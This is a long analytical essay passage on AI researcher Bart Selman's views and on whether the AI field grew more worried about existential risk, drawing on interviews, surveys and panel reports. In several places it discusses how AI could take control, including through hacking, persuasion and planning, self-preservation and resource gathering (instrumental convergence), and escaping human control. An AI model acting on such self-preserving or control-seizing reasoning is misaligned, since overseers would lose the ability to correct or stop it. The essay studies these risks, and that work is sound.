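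Many hardness results also relied on an unproved assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It says that the worst-case running time for 3-SAT, the form of satisfiability in which each condition involves at most three variables, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that one of its models had found the core algorithm with no human input. Lance Fortnow, who had argued in 2009 that people can think in ways no computer can, noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

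The "ten more elements" rule is therefore too pessimistic for 3-SAT. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the number of doublings grows only with the square root of the number of variables. A computer that could handle 2,500 variables would then handle about 3,600 if it were a thousand times faster. But 10,000 variables would still take about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second. It is still unknown whether any method can solve 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows only like a square, a cube or some other fixed power of the number of variables. This is the P versus NP question. Mathematicians proved decades ago that no such method exists for Go on boards of any size.

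The refutation also exposes a weakness in any forecast based on today's methods, because a machine found a better method for the central problem of Selman's own field.

### Sokoban and the missing corner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a warehouse worker pushes boxes around a grid until each is on a goal square. The worker can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

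In *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (2021), Feng, Gomes and Selman measured how quickly conventional planning programs slow down as solutions get longer. They had the programs solve the final stretch of a puzzle that takes 210 pushes, then longer and longer stretches. A planner that had won an international competition in 2018 needed 58 minutes for 90 pushes and three hours for 100. At that rate, a computer a thousand times faster would let it solve about 60 more pushes, still far short of 210. Roughly twenty years of work on such planners had added fewer than 30 pushes.

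In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020) got past this barrier with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding success. A program that pushes boxes at random never solves a hard puzzle, so it never earns a reward. They therefore started with easier versions that kept the puzzle's walls but only two of its boxes and two of its goals, chosen at random. A neural network guided the search by suggesting pushes and estimating the distance to a solution, and it learned from the results. When the success rate stopped rising, they added a box.

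They tested their program on six puzzles that four leading solvers had failed to solve. It solved four, each within a day. The best specialized solver, given the same extra time, solved one. In 2021 they had the program choose its own practice puzzles, favoring those it solved only some of the time. With this and other improvements, it solved 179 of 225 previously unsolved puzzles, while a version close to the 2020 method solved 30.

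In his 2021 podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, Selman cautioned that although the network could solve puzzles of 1,500 to 2,000 steps, it had never formed the concept of a corner. It avoided a particular corner only if it had seen a box get stuck there, whereas a human player works out in the first minute that boxes get stuck in corners. He said his students had to see the experiment before they believed him.

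The two papers do not fully support his account. The first describes plans of over 200 pushes and the second describes plans of several hundred, while 2,000 is the limit at which the 2021 program stopped searching. (Selman may have been counting the worker's moves, which far outnumber the pushes.) Neither paper reports an experiment on corners, and the 2020 paper gives the corner rule as an example of knowledge that a network can learn and generalize. His account is still plausible for the 2020 networks, because each trained on a single puzzle whose walls never moved. A network can do well on such a puzzle by learning which squares are fatal, without learning what they have in common.

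The 2020 paper offers better evidence for his point. As the networks mastered puzzles with more boxes, they got worse at easier ones they had already solved. Feng and colleagues remarked that a chess player who becomes a grandmaster, by contrast, does not start losing to beginners.

Selman regarded the corner as a small example of the alignment problem. Training rewards the result, and a program can get the result without learning something people find obvious. If the missing piece were a moral rule, a performance test might never reveal the gap. He said much the same of machine translation, predicting that researchers would find that the network "understands next to nothing about a text". That claim is hard to defend now that networks of the same general kind also answer questions about the text. Earlier in the interview, he had said he'd learned never to say that deep learning can't do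 something.

Feng and colleagues suggested that people could inspect and simulate a planner's output for safety before acting on it, which fits the safeguards Selman had proposed in 2015. A Sokoban plan is easy to check this way because the game is played on a grid with fixed rules, but a plan for running a company depends on how other people react, which nobody can simulate with much confidence.

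### An uneven superintelligence

In the same interview, Selman said that AGI and superintelligence were almost inevitable. Before deep learning, many researchers had thought artificial neurons were far too simple to reproduce what the brain does, but they turned out to be enough. The only obstacle he could imagine was some aspect of cognition that nobody could model, which he thought unlikely.

The interviewer, Lucas Perry, then asked how soon superintelligence would follow AGI, which was the question behind the FLI grant. Selman gave no figure. He doubted there could be an entity that "dominates our intelligence uniformly". He compared meeting a superintelligence to having dinner with a much cleverer person who is brilliant on certain subjects and otherwise like anyone else. He expected machines to be vastly better at mathematics, science and problems with many conflicting criteria, but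 he thought a superintelligence might be as stuck as people are on what to do about income inequality.

Perry objected that a superintelligence might run emulations of 10,000 human minds. It would then contain human intelligence as one of its parts, and so dominate in every area. Selman replied that it would excel only if people asked it the right questions. A stronger reply is that 10,000 emulated people can do only what 10,000 people can do, and far more than that have worked on inequality without solving it, but this assumes the emulations think at human speed. At a thousand times that speed, they would do ten million years of thinking in one year, and would probably have something new to say about taxes.

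Superintelligent machines might still fail to solve inequality if the economy is too complex to predict. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites Anderson and Lawrence, who think that the complexity of the environment limits prediction and therefore intelligence. People also disagree about the goal. A machine could work out how a tax would affect growth and poverty, but somebody would still have to decide how much growth to give up.

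Even so, inequality is an odd example for Selman to choose. It is a problem with many conflicting criteria, and he had just listed handling such problems among the machine's strengths. He also hoped that a superintelligence might model everybody's mind and help people reach a moral consensus. A machine that could do that would probably win most political debates, whether or not it was right.

The bigger problem is that uneven abilities offer little protection. A machine could take control from people by being better at only a few things, such as breaking into computers, persuading and planning. Unevenness may provide some warning, though, because some dangerous abilities would probably appear in machines that still lacked the others.

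### Danger and values

Selman accepted that AI poses an existential risk, which he described as "runaway intelligence systems not properly controlled". He did not know how near it was, and he expected attacks on computer networks to come sooner and take up most of people's attention. When Perry asked what he feared over the next 50 to 100 years, he named autonomous weapons, which he said could wipe out humanity, and a small group that uses AI to grab most of the world's resources. Both dangers come from people who have powerful machines, and he did not mention runaway AI in that answer.

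Selman had a clearer view of how alignment might fail, based on social media. A very simple program can keep people online by showing a video to a sample of users, then showing it more widely if they watch. Hardly anyone foresaw the harm, and the companies were slow to fix it because keeping people online made money. Selman feared that AI systems would likewise be so useful and profitable that companies would give alignment low priority.

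Selman strongly supported research on alignment but complained that the people doing it sometimes "gloss over" the question of whose values a machine should have. He had been surprised that people differed over values even within one country, and on matters such as equality, where he would have expected everyone to agree.

His complaint is fair, but it applies to only part of the problem. Even if everyone agreed on an aim, engineers would find it hard to give it to a machine reliably. And people who disagree about equality nearly all want to survive and to be able to switch off a machine that goes wrong. The question of whose values to use becomes most pressing if the engineers succeed, because whoever chooses a machine's aims can then rely on it to pursue them.

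### The forecasts of 2018 and 2021

Selman told Creighton in 2018 that in ten years people would still find machines "very much lacking in understanding". He said machines would probably have built up a young adult's knowledge in twenty or thirty years. In 2021 he estimated that AGI was 20 to 25 years away, but added that nobody could be certain.

The ten years are not over until 2028, but the first forecast already looks too cautious. Creighton's example was that machines would probably fail to infer that a person in a soccer outfit riding a bicycle down a street is a soccer player. Chatbots that accept pictures now do this easily. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 final answers right.

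Selman could still defend his position because "understanding" is a vague word. He told Perry that an intelligent system must know what it doesn't know. Some of the best models are bad at this. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly.

Forecasters disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported much later median dates, 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records. Selman's range is close to these medians. But the Institute's respondents were judging a stricter milestone, AI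 that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and they answered in April and May, before AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Selman's dates now look more likely to be too late than too early.

Selman was right that machines would surpass people in mathematics while keeping odd gaps elsewhere, but wrong about how they would become more general. He expected specialized systems to merge, combining two or three tasks at first and eventually a thousand, and he expected robots that assist people to arrive well before AGI. Instead, companies got much of the generality from single models trained on enormous amounts of text, and chatbots spread far faster than household robots.

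### President of AAAI, and since

Selman was president of AAAI from 2020 to 2022. He told Perry that the risks of AI had received disproportionate attention and that part of AAAI's mission was to make politicians in Washington aware of the benefits. He also wanted the government to build a national AI infrastructure, with data and computing power shared by universities and other groups, so that a few large companies would not control the research. AAAI had begun asking authors to consider the social impact of their work. He said AAAI had room for papers on existential risk among its roughly 10,000 submissions and that he would encourage them, but he had not personally seen one.

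Perry pointed out that sharing the most advanced systems could speed up AGI and help people with bad intentions. Selman agreed but thought openness was safer overall, since more researchers could examine each system. Perry asked why anyone would share a machine that could make every later discovery faster than its rivals. Selman answered that science has no endpoint. This doesn't answer the question, because the owner of such a machine would have little need for other people's discoveries.

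Selman's presidential address in February 2022 was mostly about progress. According to AIhub's *Bart Selman’s presidential address at #AAAI2022* (2022), he reviewed the effects of deep learning and gave three examples of AI assisting scientific discovery.

The following year he signed three public letters that differ considerably in tone. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, lists him third among its prominent signatories. Its supporters asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". He and Horvitz both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both also joined 17 other past, current and incoming presidents of AAAI in signing a milder letter about errors, bias,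 privacy, criminal misuse and jobs, which does not call for a pause or mention extinction.

The pause letter is the hardest to reconcile with his earlier views. In 2015 he had preferred safeguards to restrictions, and he ended the 2021 interview by warning researchers not to let worry stop them from developing AI's benefits. The requested pause covered only the largest systems, so he could sign without opposing AI research in general. Still, he had now endorsed a restriction on building AI as well as research on making it safe.

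Selman is calmer when he speaks for himself. In *The State of AI* (Selman, 2024), his slides for a May 2024 panel of the National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation, he described an "incredible acceleration of progress" and asked for shared models he called "ScienceGPT" and "EngineeringGPT". He listed safety among the aims of academic research and did not mention existential risk. In an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute on why he cares about that risk, he wrote that nobody can fully understand AI's future path and that "we need to devote research resources" to guard against the danger.

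## Whether the field changed its mind

In Puerto Rico, Selman told an audience FLI had invited that AI researchers had changed their minds. Researchers may well have become more worried as machines learned to recognize images and speech. But FLI may also have gathered people who were already inclined to worry, while most of the field kept its earlier view.

If experts who doubted a danger come to accept it on new evidence, outsiders who rely on expert opinion have some reason to accept it too, but not if the views at the meetings changed only because different people were invited.

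The views found at a meeting can depend heavily on who attends. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The audience's average answer, before anyone had spoken, was 50.5 percent. The researchers' average was 16.2 percent, and their median was 5 percent. People who attend an event about a risk are clearly not typical researchers, though slightly different wording and two years of progress in AI may also explain part of the gap.

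### Who went to the FLI meetings

One way around this problem is to follow the same people over time, starting with the 25 panelists whom Horvitz and Selman led in 2009. The participant list in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes five of them, and Conn's attendance list for Asilomar in 2017 includes eight. Horvitz helped organize both meetings, but neither list shows him as present. A later panel on the future of AI research, whose report is AAAI (2025), included seven of the 25.

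| 2009 panelist | Puerto Rico, 2015 | Asilomar, 2017 | AAAI panel, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Boden | attended | attended | |
| Tom Dietterich | attended | attended | member |
| Oren Etzioni | | attended | member |
| Eric Horvitz | organizer | organizer | member |
| Alan Mackworth | | | member |
| Tom Mitchell | attended | attended | |
| Andrew Ng | | attended | |
| David Parkes | attended | | |
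| Bart Selman | attended, organizer | attended, organizer | member |
| Peter Stone | | | member |
| Milind Tambe | | | member |
| Manuela Veloso | | attended | |
| Michael Wellman | | attended | |

Ten of the 25 therefore had some part in the FLI meetings, and 15 had none (one of them, David Waltz, died in 2012).

The Puerto Rico meeting did bring together many people who were already worried. The Future of Life Institute's group photograph names 79 people, at least 18 of whom worked for or had helped found one of four organizations concerned with catastrophic risks: FLI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and research centers at Oxford and Cambridge. But leaders of the AI field also attended. The photograph includes Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Francesca Rossi, then president of the body that runs the main international AI conference.

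Attendance is also a poor guide to opinion. McAllester, who had dissented from the 2009 panel's skepticism, appears on neither list, while Etzioni and Ng, two of the best-known skeptics, went to Asilomar. Dietterich, Selman and Veloso had a practical reason to go, since they were presenting research there that FLI had paid for.

### What the panelists said later

Apart from Selman, Horvitz is the clearest example of a change of mind. In January 2015, the month of the Puerto Rico conference, he said in an interview that he fundamentally didn't think people would lose control of AI, so FLI can't have chosen him as an organizer because he expected that. In 2023 he and Selman both signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. But people could sign it without any view on how AI might cause extinction, and Horvitz may have been thinking mainly of misuse.

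Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, stayed skeptical, though he had worked on safety himself. In 1994 he and Dan Weld published a paper on how to keep software agents from doing harm. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as rejecting the popular dystopian vision because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". A chess program can beat everyone alive without having any plans of its own. Etzioni was right that engineers can build intelligence and autonomy separately. But customers will pay for both together, and companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

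Ng also stayed skeptical. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, who answered skeptical colleagues in his book *Human Compatible*, thought a better comparison was planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. In 2023 Ng accused some large technology companies of stoking fear of extinction to hold back open-source competitors.

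McAllester had little need to change his mind. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 list of prominent researchers who took the danger seriously, quotes him as calling self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He argued on his blog that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, so it was prudent to start thinking about how to make it friendly. He expected the early versions to be safe and a good test bed for such ideas.

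That list includes Hans Moravec, who had predicted machines with human-level intelligence by 2040, and Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London who had taken the singularity very seriously since 2006. Neither was on the 2009 panel. AAAI had selected the panel's participants too, so comparing the panel with the Puerto Rico meeting probably exaggerates how far the field moved.

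Signatures need similarly careful reading. Etzioni and Yann LeCun, who was then head of AI research at Facebook, both signed the 2015 open letter, which asked only for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Signing it didn't mean that either man expected an intelligence explosion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. The 2023 statement is better evidence of concern because it mentions extinction, but it doesn't mention an intelligence explosion either.

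### Interest before FLI

Mainstream researchers were already discussing the subject before FLI existed. In August 2013 Russell chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" in Beijing at IJCAI, the conference series where Horvitz and Selman had presented their findings in 2009. Bryson (2013), one of the five speakers, described the event in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*. It was held on a Friday afternoon after the ordinary research talks had ended, and she had wondered whether everyone would go sightseeing. She found the hall full, with a bigger crowd than at many of the main lectures.

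The speakers disagreed about whether humanity ever faces threats to its existence. One optimist said that disasters destroy only a group of people, not everyone. Bryson answered, "Groups are getting bigger." Sebastian Thrun, another of the 2009 panelists, was extremely optimistic and seemed to want the audience not to be afraid.

A full hall is evidence of curiosity, but people also go to debates to hear an idea refuted. Russell gave more direct evidence in a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, where he said he had found that senior researchers who had never expressed concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". That supports a real change of mind, though Russell was campaigning for the cause and people may have told him what he wanted to hear.

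In August 2025 the same conference series held a debate on how far off artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence were. IJCAI's *How far are we away from Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) advertised four researchers, including Yoshua Bengio. In 2013, speakers had still been discussing what would happen if researchers succeeded.

### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey, on Etzioni's behalf, to 193 of its fellows, researchers honored for sustained contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. The question used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows replied, or 41 percent:

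| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that about 92 percent of the fellows considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He published the result under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity. BioEdge quotes one fellow who wrote: "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

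Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. Russell had himself answered the poll with "more than 25 years", so Etzioni was counting one of the field's most worried members as unworried. Russell and Dafoe suggested that an equally good headline would have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. They also asked whether anyone would ignore climate change because its worst effects were more than 25 years away.

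Etzioni's critics were right about the poll, but their own evidence was limited. They cited Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reports a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, one of them the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of the respondents in this group saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But only 29 of the 100 had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. Etzioni answered that he and his critics agreed on the need for data, and he apologized for quoting an AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

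The poll is still useful because the fellows are close to the group from which AAAI drew its 2009 panel. Three-quarters of those who replied expected superintelligence eventually. But even those who answered "never" may have worried about AI. Selman doubts that any machine will surpass people in every area, so he could reasonably have chosen that answer and still considered AI an existential risk. Nobody had polled the fellows in 2009, so the results cannot show whether they had changed their minds.

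### Larger surveys

The best evidence of change comes from surveys that repeated their questions. Katja Grace, who attended both FLI meetings, led one in 2016. Slate Star Codex reported that 352 of 1,634 researchers replied. Grace and her colleagues invited people who had published at major AI conferences and, unlike Müller and Bostrom, did not give extra weight to meetings of futurists. They repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778. The 2023 survey also included people who had published at AAAI's own conference.

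In 2016 the respondents gave even odds that by 2061 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 the date was 2060, and in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047. But the median chance they gave of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent in all three surveys.

Between 2016 and 2023 researchers changed their estimates of when advanced AI would arrive, but the typical researcher did not become more pessimistic about its long-term outcome. These figures would not show any earlier shift, in the years Selman was talking about.

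It is also unclear whether an estimate of 5 percent would have counted as concern in 2009. The panelists reported skepticism about large-scale loss of control but gave no numbers. A panelist who put the chance at 5 percent could have accepted that wording and later signed the 2023 statement without changing the estimate.

The numbers are not very reliable. In 2023, 1,321 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 percent. Another group, asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 percent. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so many respondents were probably giving rough impressions. Only about 15 percent of the people invited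 had replied, and those with strong views may have been the most willing to do so.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* examines the reasons behind such answers through a survey of 111 AI experts. While 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the argument that a machine with almost any goal has reasons to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help it reach the goal. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. They may be less worried because they have never heard the main argument, or people who find a danger implausible may not bother to learn the terms used to discuss it.

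### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz's study at Stanford also grew out of the 2009 panel, but its first conclusions showed much less concern than the discussions in Puerto Rico. Stone chaired the group that wrote the first report, in 2016, and Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, Parkes and Tambe were members. All five had been on the 2009 panel. The same number of panelists went to Puerto Rico, and Parkes did both. The group found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The word "imminent" leaves open the possibility of a longer-term threat, much as "too early to worry" did in Selman's later account of the 2009 panel.

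The second report, in 2021, discussed misplaced faith in technical solutions, disinformation and discrimination as pressing dangers. The third appeared in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, introduced it as an account of how AI entered everyday life. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) includes the university's description of AI as "a technology that has outrun both expectations and governance". According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the third report's panel also concluded that scaling, or improving AI by making models larger, was hitting limits.

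Horvitz set up the study to examine how AI affects people and society, so its panels spend most of their time on effects that already exist. Their reports are good evidence of what established researchers consider urgent, but weaker evidence of what those researchers would say if asked directly about superintelligence.

### AAAI returns to the subject

The closest successor to the 2009 panel is the one that Rossi convened as president of AAAI in 2024. It had 24 other members, including the seven from 2009. Russell and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University led the chapter on ethics and safety, which treated loss of control very differently from the earlier panel. They set out the argument that people find it hard to specify objectives correctly, so a very capable machine will probably pursue the wrong ones. It will also have reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, and people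 would be unable to stop it. They called current alignment methods "extremely brittle" and asked what early signs might show that AI systems were escaping human control.

In 2009 Horvitz and Selman had traced the alarm about AI to novels, films and futurists. Conitzer and Russell instead explained why AI researchers had been calm. The field had gone through several "winters", periods when funding and reputation collapsed after researchers promised too much, so researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future and left it to philosophers such as Bostrom. If that is correct, the field's silence before 2015 was partly a professional habit. That makes it weaker evidence about the danger than a considered judgment would be, though an opinion held out of habit can still be correct.

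The chapter is limited evidence of whether the field changed its mind, because Russell and Conitzer had both held FLI grants, and Rossi and Russell had helped organize both FLI meetings. AAAI had certainly become more willing to assign the subject to people with such ties. In December 2025 it began a series of video discussions of the report. The first was on AGI, and AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) lists Horvitz and Russell among the three speakers.

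AAAI also surveyed the wider community and received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students. Among those who answered the questions on ethics and safety, 75 percent named misinformation as a pressing challenge and 59 percent named privacy. Most thought that researchers working on present harms and those working on long-term risks should coordinate better.

The best-known result, reported in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, is that 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Brookings and Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* both describe this as a share of all 475 respondents. The number who answered the question was probably smaller, because people chose which topics to answer. Only 31 percent, for example, answered the questions on robots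 and other embodied AI. The question also covered only one route to AGI, so the result doesn't show how many respondents expected AGI by some other route or feared it.

The respondents were clearer about what to do. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* reports that 77 percent prioritized an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI, but 70 percent opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place. By then, Selman had signed the call for a six-month pause on the largest systems. The pause was a milder measure than halting AGI research, but supporting it probably put him on the cautious side of the society he had recently led.
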